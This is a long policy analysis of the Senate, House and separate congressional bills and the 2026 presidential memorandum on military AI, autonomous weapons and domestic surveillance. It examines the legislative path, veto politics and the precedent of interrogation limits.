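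The same clause describes the whole section as temporary, applying only until the technology matures and needs less direct oversight. It sets no date and does not specify who would decide when that point has been reached.

### Three prohibitions

Unless another statute provides otherwise, the Senate bill would forbid DOD to use AI or autonomy for three purposes. The first is "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023, according to Liang. The Senate bill would still let AI help choose nuclear targets or warn of an incoming attack. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would not violate the ban, since a human would have made the decision.

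The bill also bans lethal force by an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Because the bill's levels rank danger, it is unclear what would violate this ban. A DOD lawyer could argue that assigning a weapon to Level 2 and putting it through the reviews is enough to comply.

The third ban comes closest to Anthropic's limit on surveillance. It covers monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States, as well as collecting, querying or analyzing information about them. It applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems aimed at data bought from brokers. It protects anyone reasonably believed to be in the country, including foreigners, but not Americans abroad.

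The drafters then weakened much of this ban with two qualifications. They limited at least part of it to conduct "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution", and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data. They also exempted "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". No general law forbids agencies to buy and analyze such data, so DOD could argue that it was complying with the law. That would restore "any lawful use" in a statute meant to limit it. The text allows, but does not require, a stricter reading under which an agency would need a law that specifically authorizes the activity. DOD's own lawyers would be the first to decide which reading applies.

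The section's limited scope may weaken the ban further. If section 1647 covers only lethal weapons and targeting, a program that profiles people for an intelligence file falls outside it. Courts avoid readings that leave a clause with almost no effect, so a judge might apply the ban as written, despite the scope limit. The section also requires a privacy assessment for AI that uses protected personal or medical records, which makes little sense in a law about targeting alone. Perhaps the drafters narrowed the scope late and did not adjust the privacy provisions.

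### The House bill

The House version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or H.R. 8800. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, introduced it in May with Adam Smith, the ranking Democrat. The committee's draft of the technology provisions includes a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", which leaves the content of the policy to DOD. Other sections would create a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

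Such a review has some value if the committees question DOD about the result, but it is a weak way to set limits. Hegseth could meet a requirement to update the policy by loosening it, and the president had ordered an update anyway.

The House bill has one idea that would improve the Senate's, a pilot program in Section 231 for technology that can authenticate a human authorization and show who gave it. The Senate bill requires records of what operators did, and those records would be more useful if nobody could forge or alter an approval after a disputed strike.

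### The separate bills and what the Senate took from them

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 4 with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced their bill on June 8, two days before the committee finished its work. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted Reed and Coons's language into the draft NDAA, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The speed shows in section 1647, where one rule refers to exemptions in subsection (c), its own subsection, although the exceptions are in subsection (d).

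| Sponsors | What distinguishes the bill | What happened to it in the Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and Coons | General rules on human judgment, with looser protection against domestic surveillance than some other Democratic proposals | The committee text largely follows it |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | No fielding of unsupervised autonomous weapons until the test director certifies them | The committee kept the definitions, design features and incident record, and dropped the certification |
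| Kirsten Gillibrand | Bans AI in targeting nuclear weapons | The committee banned AI only from the launch decision |
| Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff, in separate bills | More specific protection against domestic surveillance, according to Liang | The committee chose the less specific wording |

The committee copied Kelly's definition of ultimate human responsibility, his six design features and most of his incident record almost word for word. It also kept his rule that operators can report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal.

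It left out the provisions that gave the most power to people who do not develop the weapons. Kelly's bill covers any weapon able to choose and attack targets without human supervision. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify that each one works safely and reliably and leaves people ultimately responsible. Before that, an independent team would try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon under realistic conditions. DOD would have to retest it after any significant software update. The Director's office would publish its testing standards within 18 months, and the committees would get a classified briefing on incidents at least every six months.

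The Senate text requires the same director to ensure that systems work, but it assigns the review before fielding to the under secretary, whose office promotes new technology. Kelly's bill would let the test director stop a weapon rather than only advise on it, but a secretary who wanted the weapon badly enough could pressure the director or ask the president to replace them.

Kelly's bill also has gaps. It has no rule on surveillance or nuclear launch, and it qualifies three of its design features with the same phrase as the Senate text, "when appropriate given system design".

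### The president's memorandum

On June 5, while Congress was drafting its rules, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and requires DOD to review the directive every year. The new edition must ensure that DOD adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, meaning that someone can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but it does not mention judgment over the use of force. Hegseth could keep, loosen or replace the 2023 standard within those terms.

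The deadline was September 3, but by early December the press had apparently not reported a new edition. It is unclear whether DOD missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it. The 2023 edition is therefore the latest the public can read, while the Senate bill and the companies' contracts refer to a policy that may have changed.

The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". Among other restrictions, that guidance barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free assembly, and required them to keep a human involved in carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons.

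NSPM-11 replaces the list with a general statement against censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because the law already prohibits it.

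NSPM-11 also addresses DOD's dispute with suppliers by directing agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year but must report them to two White House advisers. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

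The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the memorandum's policy on suppliers as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Officials will probably use it that way, but the policy concerns a company's ability to interfere. Taken literally, it threatens OpenAI more than Anthropic, unless DOD's signature on OpenAI's contract counts as approval. OpenAI runs its own filters, while Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov after delivery.

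Congress could override any of this by statute.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a DOD intelligence office buys a month of phone location data from a broker. An AI model finds every phone that was at a protest in Chicago, tracks each one to its owner's home, and writes a profile of the owner listing their name, employer and other protests they attended.

Anthropic's terms would forbid this surveillance because it covers thousands of Americans at once. They might allow a search for a single person, because the red line concerns mass surveillance.

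The Privacy Act of 1974 already creates one obstacle, because it generally bars agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights. Some courts have broadly interpreted its exception for authorized law enforcement activity, and the office might invoke that exception by saying it was looking for threats to a nearby base.

The Senate bill would add little to this. Its exemption for lawful activities would not cover the office's work if that work violated the Privacy Act, but probably would if the work had a legal basis. The bill's scope is also narrow, so its ban might not apply at all. Kelly's bill does not address the case, and the House bill leaves it to existing law and DOD's policy.

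Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy enemy artillery in a valley within the next hour. An operator plans to approve each strike by radio, but the enemy jams the link. The drones then choose and attack artillery on their own until the hour is up.

If Claude chose the targets, the drones would cross Anthropic's red line when the link failed, because no person would act between the choice of a target and the strike. But in February Amodei endorsed partly autonomous weapons like those Ukraine uses, so he might have accepted drones that attacked only targets a person had already chosen.

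Under the Senate bill, the drones would need two reviews and all the tests. A reviewer could approve them because they operate within an area and time set by the commander. The provision on jamming calls for manual control, which an operator cannot exercise without a radio link, so DOD would rely on the phrase "when appropriate given system design". An opponent would point to the unqualified duty to monitor weapons "consistently", which nobody could do for these drones during jamming. DOD would answer that the detailed design rules allow for this problem. In wartime, DOD could invoke the wartime clause instead.

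Kelly's bill has no wartime clause. Because the drones can choose targets without supervision, DOD could not field them until the test director had certified them after trials that included jamming.

| Rules | Profiling protesters from purchased data | Drones that choose targets after jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red lines | Forbidden when it covers many Americans | Forbidden |
| Senate committee's bill | Probably allowed if DOD has a lawful basis | Probably allowed after reviews and tests, and perhaps without them in wartime |
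| Kelly's bill | Not addressed | Allowed only after the test director certifies the drones |
| House bill | Left to existing law and DOD policy | Left to DOD policy |

Anthropic's limits are stricter than the proposed laws in both cases. Congress may reasonably decide to allow the drones, because a weapon that stops working whenever an enemy jams it is not much use. But Congress should make that decision openly. It could require a person to approve the type of target, the area and the time limit before launch, and require the drones to stop attacking once they reach any of those limits. Commanders could follow that rule without a radio link to the drones.

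Congress needs to protect protesters from AI profiling more firmly than the bills do. The Senate could delete the exemption for lawful activities, require a court order or a statute that specifically permits the profiling, and state that the ban applies to all DOD AI, whether or not it supports targeting.

### Objections and replies

Critics who find the Senate bill too loose can point to its instruction to maximize autonomy, its qualifications on human control and its wartime clause. Its defenders can reply that human approval is not always much of a safeguard. An officer who approves hundreds of AI suggestions a day may be checking almost nothing, and good testing and honest records might save more lives than requiring another approval. This is a serious argument, but the bill requires the records only "to the maximum extent practicable", and in wartime DOD might claim that it can also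 skip the tests.

The opposite objection is that Congress would slow the military down. In its memorandum, the White House complains that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" on AI adoption while rivals built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Two reviews, twelve testing requirements and approvals that expire after three years are a burden for software that changes every few weeks. Kelly's rule on retesting after significant updates would be an even greater burden.

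Unreliable weapons also hurt the side that uses them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. People supervised those systems but had little time to question the computers' output. The Senate bill exempts supervised missile defenses, which are much the same kind of system, from every requirement except incident reporting. The exemption includes the testing rules, which seem the least worth cutting to save time.

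DOD's supporters also argue that a law is unnecessary because Directive 3000.09 already requires human judgment and DOD says it has no wish to conduct mass surveillance. NSPM-11 weakened that argument, because in that one document the president withdrew a rule against profiling people for their political activity and ordered a new weapons policy within three months. Changing a statute would require Congress to pass another law. But much of the Senate bill's protection would still depend on DOD policy, because the bill refers to successor directives and largely leaves DOD to define human judgment.

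Definitions pose a harder problem for anyone drafting a statute. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues that DOD should update its existing definitions. A definition in a statute could become outdated as the technology changes, but DOD could narrow a definition it controls whenever it wanted to field something new. Congress could write the definition into law and let DOD propose changes that take effect only if Congress approves them.

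## What it takes to enact a limit

The Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance were still a proposal at the start of December 2026. To become law, they needed the consent of House negotiators, a majority in each chamber, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. At any of these points, somebody can remove or weaken a rule, often for reasons unrelated to AI.

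### The path of the fiscal 2027 bill

The votes in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

| Step | What it takes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services Committee | Majority | Passed 44–12 on June 4 |
| Senate Armed Services Committee | Majority | Passed 18–9 on June 10 |
| House rule for debating the bill | Majority | Failed 198–224 on June 30; a second rule passed 214–211 on July 21 |
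| Senate vote to take up the bill | 60 votes | Failed 50–46 on July 14 |
| House passage | Majority | Passed 216–212 on July 22 |
| Common text | Agreement between the chambers' negotiators | Not released by December 4 |
| Final votes | Majority in each chamber, after 60 votes to end debate in the Senate | Still to come |
| President | Signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto | Still to come |

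These margins were unusually narrow. In 2025 the Senate committee approved its bill 26–1, and the House committee voted 55–2. The Iran war accounts for much of the change. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that by supporting any defense bill "we are de facto supporting this war with no end in sight" (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

The Senate committee wrote its bill in closed session, so the public could not watch members settle the wording on autonomous weapons. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments get a floor vote. It allowed 320, and any others did not get one.

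The second House rule also attached the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, and Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass it. The House therefore sent the Senate a defense bill with a section that the Senate was almost certain to reject. Mike Rogers, the House committee's chair, called the vote "just a single step in a long process" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

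Senate Democrats blocked debate on the committee's bill because of the war. Their votes stalled AI rules that two Democrats, Reed and Coons, had largely written. They also kept senators from offering amendments, so Kelly could not ask the full Senate to restore the test director's power to certify weapons, and Schiff could not propose tighter wording on surveillance. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with a version that only a Senate committee had approved.

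Congress enacted the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025 even though the Senate never passed its own version.

### How negotiators drop a provision

In a formal conference, congressional rules discourage negotiators from adding matters that neither chamber passed. In most recent years, however, the chairs and ranking members of the two armed services committees have led private talks to work out a text, and those rules do not apply to such talks. Lobbyists write to these four leaders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), for example, is addressed to Wicker, Rogers, Reed and Smith.

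If a provision falls in another committee's jurisdiction, that committee's leaders normally have to consent too. An objection from the Intelligence or Judiciary committee could therefore be enough to remove the Senate bill's ban on domestic surveillance.

Members outside the negotiations get one vote on the whole package. In 2025 the negotiators released their text on the night of Sunday, December 7, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). The House passed it three days later. The bill ran to almost 3,100 pages, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). A member who wanted a missing clause back could only vote against the entire bill, including the troops' pay raise.

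The final fiscal 2026 bill left out a provision on the right to repair military equipment. Manufacturers often keep the manuals, parts and software that troops would need to make repairs. Elle Ekman, a Marine officer, wrote in 2019 about watching colleagues in Okinawa pack up engines and ship them to contractors in the United States because the contract required it. In 2025 Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, proposed making contractors give the military fair access to repair materials. Both chambers put a version in their bills, and Hegseth had already told the Army to seek such terms in its contracts.

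Trade associations for defense manufacturers opposed the requirement. They argued that it would expose manufacturers' intellectual property and discourage commercial firms from selling to DOD, and that DOD could already negotiate for repair data. The final text omitted the requirement, and no recorded vote shows who insisted on leaving it out.

The repair dispute resembles the Anthropic dispute in one respect. In both, a supplier's terms limited what the military could do with a product after buying it, and DOD wanted those limits removed. On repairs, DOD had allies in both parties and both chambers but still lost to the industry in Congress. Two months later, Hegseth acted on his own and gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its terms.

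The measure to override state AI laws failed differently, because neither chamber had included it in its defense bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add a similar measure during the NDAA negotiations, with Trump's public support. State attorneys general, state legislators and several prominent Republicans objected, and in early December Scalise gave up on adding it to the defense bill. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

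Closed talks can remove a popular clause, but they can also insert one that neither chamber has debated. Supporters of section 702 hoped to renew it this way in 2026. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democrats feared Republicans would use the weeks after the election to force through their preferred AI bill.

Removing a provision from the NDAA does not always settle the issue. The 2025 negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before customers in China, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. A year later, several stricter bills on chip exports were on their way into the NDAA.

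### Where the bill stood in early December

On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the NDAA. One of them would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that the whole package might come out within days.

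The negotiators had not published their text by December 4 or disclosed what they had done with the rules on autonomous weapons or surveillance. They could keep the Senate committee's section, fall back on the House's instruction to update DOD policy, or ask for another report.

The incident record in the Senate bill probably has the best chance of enactment, because the House bill contains a program for reporting AI incidents. The ban on domestic surveillance is more likely to be dropped, because it has no counterpart in the House bill and concerns several other committees. Section 1647 as a whole is also in a weaker position than the right-to-repair rules were, since only one committee has voted for it.

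Democrats had considerable leverage over the final text. The July vote showed that Republicans could not get the bill through the Senate without them, and after winning the November elections Democrats could also threaten to wait until they controlled both chambers. *McCarthy threatens to hold up key defense bill until next year* (Harris, 2022) describes a similar threat by Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, after his party won the House in 2022. Congress passed that year's defense bill in December anyway, but it included one of his party's main demands, an end to the military's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for troops.

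Every unfinished bill expires when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A new Congress could reintroduce the same text, but committees would have to approve it again.

### When the president objects

A bill the president vetoes becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again. With every seat filled and everyone voting, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators.

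The Congressional Research Service lists six defense authorization bills that presidents have vetoed since the late 1970s. In five of those cases, Congress then passed a revised bill that the president accepted. In December 2007, for example, George W. Bush rejected the bill over a clause that he said would expose Iraq's government to lawsuits in American courts, and Congress revised the bill within weeks.

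The exception was the fiscal 2021 bill, which Trump vetoed on December 23, 2020, because it did not repeal a law that shields online platforms from lawsuits and because it required DOD to rename bases that honored Confederate officers. The House overrode him 322–87 and the Senate 81–13, the only override of his first term. Both chambers had already passed the bill by more than two-thirds.

After two-thirds of Congress passed the rule over the president's objection, the Army renamed nine bases in 2023. Defense Secretary Hegseth got around the rule in 2025 by restoring the old names, mostly by choosing other soldiers with the same surnames to honor. The House tried to reverse him in its fiscal 2026 NDAA, but negotiators dropped the provision. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted it again by 29 votes to 27, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed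 Services Committee*.

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign "almost anything that is part of that defense bill" because he wants higher defense spending and money for the Iran war. The NDAA is harder to veto than a separate AI bill would be. But Trump vetoed it in 2020, and a president seldom needs to, because the White House can get an unwelcome clause removed during negotiations, as it did with the GAIN AI Act.

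The president can also block a bill at the end of a Congress by not signing it. A bill normally becomes law without his signature after ten days, not counting Sundays. If Congress has adjourned for good by then, the unsigned bill dies and Congress cannot override him. Trump would have this option if negotiations ran into the last days of December.

### Why delegated power is hard to take back

For about fifty years, Congress had an easier way to control the executive than passing a new law. Under the legislative veto, it would grant a power by statute and reserve the right for one or both chambers, or even a single committee, to cancel particular uses of that power without the president's approval. This made it less risky for Congress to delegate broadly.

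The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in 1974 the immigration service suspended his deportation under a statute that let either chamber of Congress reverse such decisions. The House did so in December 1975, without debate or a recorded vote. The Court held that the House had in effect made law, which under the Constitution requires a vote of both chambers and a chance for the president to sign or veto. In dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly 200 statutes with similar provisions. Without them, he argued, Congress must either write impossibly detailed laws or hand over its power without keeping any check on it.

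Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act in 1976 so that the two chambers could end an emergency without the president's approval. After *Chadha*, Congress had to let the president veto that decision. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency and diverted $3.6 billion in military construction money to a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248–181 to override him, short of the two-thirds required.

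This imbalance applies to the powers in the Anthropic dispute. Congress needed ordinary majorities and a president's signature to create the supply-chain designation laws. A president who wants to keep that power can veto a bill narrowing it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses, but since *Chadha*, Congress can only impose a binding block through a resolution the president can veto.

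Congress still has some ways to keep control that *Chadha* permits:

- A law can require Congress's approval in advance, for example before DOD changes a statutory definition of autonomous weapons. Inaction then leaves the old rule in place.
- A power can expire unless Congress renews it, as with most of the Defense Production Act.
- Committees can insist on informal consent, as with the Boeing tanker lease. Their refusal does not bind DOD, but DOD will need them again the next year.

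Advance approval by Congress makes sense for a rule that should rarely change, such as who may authorize an attack. It would work poorly for technical testing standards, because Congress might take a year to approve an obvious correction.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies spend money on lobbying while Congress writes a bill and on elections that decide who will write the next one. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. At the December hearing, the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The bill's successors advanced after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a suspected Chinese spy made Congress much less receptive to the company.

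In the 2026 elections, AI industry money went to both opponents and supporters of AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that set out to discourage regulation with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. By October the fund had reported a quarter with no new donations, and groups that favor safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. In February, Anthropic had given $20 million to one of these groups, Public First Action. Its founders include Brad Carson, the former Army lawyer who showed how DOD might interpret OpenAI's contract to get around its limits.

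This spending mostly concerned general AI regulation and state laws, so it is weak evidence of how members will vote on autonomous weapons. But it makes Anthropic a large donor in the politics around its own dispute with DOD. Opponents of Anthropic's two limits can point to that whenever Congress considers enacting similar ones, even if the case for the law is good.

The defense industry's interests are more mixed than its stand on repairs suggests. Makers of autonomous weapons have reason to welcome the Senate bill's instruction to maximize autonomy, but also to dislike Kelly's rule that the test director must certify their products. Clear standards could also help them, because a company can plan for the tests its drone has to pass if it knows what they are.

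### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). These majorities will let them chair committees, set the schedule and issue subpoenas. They will still need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes.

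Investigations will therefore change sooner than laws. In 2026 Warren, Raskin, Garcia and others could only request documents, but from January, committees that Democrats control can subpoena them. Ed Markey predicted on election night that Congress would issue a large number of subpoenas. DOD can still resist, since the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute DOD officials for contempt. AI companies are easier to investigate because they cannot claim executive privilege and they hold their own copies of the contracts that the government has released only in redacted form. Committees with the right clearances could also see the classified agreements.

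The Senate majority can refuse to confirm nominees as well, which gives Democrats a say over any successor to Hegseth or Michael.

Democratic chairs will write the first drafts of the next NDAA, for fiscal 2028. By custom, ranking members become chairs, so Reed and Smith would lead the armed services committees. Reed's bill was looser on surveillance than some other Democrats wanted, so a new chair does not guarantee a tighter rule.

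Congress also hasn't settled who would lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI as of October, but incoming chairs have since lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI and had urged Hegseth to stop threatening Anthropic. A special committee could at least examine surveillance and weapons together, though other committees would probably still have to write the bills.

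Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the new majority to divide because it contains so many kinds of Democrats (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. That gives the party a reason to pass AI legislation, but not necessarily legislation on military use.

### The general AI safety bills

Three bills on the most advanced AI models were before Congress by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

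| Bill | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Requires a license before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

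These bills regulate the companies that build models, but the dispute between Anthropic and DOD was about how a customer uses them. A regulator could find a model safe to release, and DOD could then use it to profile protesters without breaking any of the rules described above. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covered AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, not to Armed Services.

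The bills could still affect the military indirectly. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company deploys a model, even internally, so evaluators might see the system a military version is based on. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Several sponsors have treated military use as a separate problem. Schiff has his own bill on military AI, and Suhas Subramanyam, who cosponsored the original FRONTIER Act, introduced Kelly's bill on autonomous weapons in the House.

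## Making the military comply with a statutory limit on AI

If Congress banned DOD from using AI to profile Americans from purchased data without a court order, DOD would have to write the ban into its regulations and contracts. Someone would have to record what users ask the models to do, and someone outside the chain of command would have to read those records. Breaches would also have to carry penalties.

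### From the statute to the user

Procurement statutes reach vendors mainly through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, DOD's rulebook for contracts, and changing it can take years. In December 2019 Congress told DOD to create a cybersecurity framework for contractors, and the matching contract clause took effect in November 2025. Congress used the same rulebook when it asked for security standards for AI vendors in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Basumallik and colleagues note that DOD may amend the rulebook "or take other similar action", and must weigh the benefits against "slowing down" AI development. Hegseth had already judged, in his January memorandum, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

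Most procurement rules do not apply to the "other transactions" that DOD signed with four AI companies in 2025. Unless Congress named those agreements in a ban, the ban would bind DOD's staff but might not be written into the agreements. If it were not, a vendor could not enforce the ban under its agreement.

If the defense secretary issues the rule as a general order, service members who break it commit a crime under military law, but civilian analysts would usually face only discipline. Either penalty depends on evidence, which senior officials can fail to keep. In 2025 DOD's inspector general investigated Hegseth's use of the Signal app to share plans for strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and handed over only some of the messages, and the app had automatically deleted others. Investigators had to rely on a transcript in *The Atlantic*, whose editor a White House official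 had added to the chat by mistake. They concluded that Hegseth had broken DOD policy, but he kept his job.

### The limits on interrogation

Congress has tried before to control a secret security practice by statute, and it took ten years to write a firm rule. In 2004 the public saw photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnam had tortured as a prisoner of war, proposed limits on interrogation. The Senate backed the limits 90 to 9, and the Detainee Treatment Act became law in December 2005.

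The Congressional Research Service's *Interrogation of Detainees* explains the act's two main rules. DOD could use only the interrogation techniques listed in the Army Field Manual, and no agency, including the CIA, could subject a detainee to "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment or punishment". Congress defined that phrase as treatment or punishment that three constitutional amendments prohibit, following the Senate's reading of the UN treaty against torture.

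Bush signed the act and published a signing statement explaining how the executive branch would interpret it. In *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense, Emergency Supplemental Appropriations*, Bush (2005) promised to read the detainee rules consistently with his authority "to supervise the unitary executive branch and as Commander in Chief". He also said that nobody could sue to enforce them. A week later he attached the same reservation to identical text in the NDAA, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2006).

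Secret legal opinions did more to weaken the act than the statement did, though the statement got more attention. In May 2005, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised the CIA that the same treaty standard did not apply to the agency's program, and that the program would meet it even if it did, in an opinion reproduced in The Torture Database. Congress then extended the standard to detainees anywhere in the world but kept the test that government lawyers had privately decided the CIA could pass.

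After the act passed, the lawyers applied that test again. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the War Crimes Act, the Detainee Treatment Act* (2007) treats the standard as a ban on conduct that "shocks the conscience", a flexible test that weighs the conduct against the government's need for it. The office considered preventing another al Qaeda attack a very great need, so it cleared six techniques, including slaps to the face and abdomen, a liquid diet of as little as 1,000 calories a day, and keeping a detainee awake for up to 96 hours. Four days later, the Office of Legal Counsel (2007) approved a technique for one interrogation on the same day as the CIA's letter about it. The government did not publish the opinion until August 2009.

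The act had some effect. The CIA's director suspended the harsh techniques when it passed, and the 2007 list left out waterboarding, which the same office had approved in 2005. But the people carrying out the program risked little. House and Senate negotiators had added a legal defense, still in the U.S. Code, for interrogators who did not know that an officially approved practice was unlawful. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice counts in their favor, so a secret opinion approving a technique helped protect whoever used it. A Justice Department inquiry into the CIA's treatment of detainees ended in 2012 without charges.

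In 2008 Congress tried to hold the CIA to the Army's interrogation manual, but President Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama imposed the rule by executive order in January 2009. In 2015 Senators John McCain and Dianne Feinstein proposed an amendment to put it into law. Feinstein told the Senate that the amendment applied the manual "to the entire U.S. Government", according to the Congressional Record, and the Senate passed it 78–21.

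| Point | 2005 act | 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the Army manual | DOD | Every agency, in any armed conflict, except law enforcement |
| Limit on the CIA | No cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment | Only techniques in the manual |
| Changes to the manual | DOD could make them freely | DOD must publish them 30 days ahead and keep out the use or threat of force |
| Outside access to detainees | None required | Notice to the Red Cross and prompt access |
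| President's position | Signed with a reservation | Signed with support |

The closed list of techniques probably did the most to make the 2015 rule firmer. A lawyer can argue that keeping someone awake for four days does not shock the conscience, but cannot so easily argue that a published manual contains a technique it omits. This advantage depends on the manual staying public. DOD considered classifying parts of it in 2006 but decided against it, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and in 2015 Congress required the manual to stay public. Congress also included no waiver or expiry date in the rule.

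The interrogation rule met less resistance than most limits on the military. In his signing statement, reprinted in Just Security's *The President's NDAA signing statement*, Obama welcomed the rule and raised constitutional objections only to the restrictions on moving Guantánamo detainees. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the CIA had last used its harsh techniques in November 2007, so Congress was confirming a change that had already happened. No president is known to have tested the rule by ordering a breach. In January 2017 Trump said that he thought torture worked, but that he would defer to his defense secretary, who opposed it.

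Even the Army interrogation manual's closed list has a disputed entry, Appendix M, which critics consider a loophole because it permits some sleep deprivation, according to Juneau Empire's *Torture is illegal, but there’s the issue of Appendix M*. Officials replied that every part of the manual requires humane treatment. Advocates later asked DOD to ban the CIA's old techniques by name so that no future administration could find a way around the rule, according to Marine Corps Times' *Army interrogation manual needs revisions to prevent torture, advocates warn*.

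### Why AI is harder to limit

The 2006 manual authorized 19 interrogation techniques, but Congress could not list every permitted use of a general-purpose AI model. The Brennan Center explains that Claude can do broad tasks such as combining and summarizing text. The same office could therefore use it on both maintenance reports and bank records. If Congress lists forbidden uses instead, it needs terms such as "mass surveillance" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", which DOD's lawyers will interpret.

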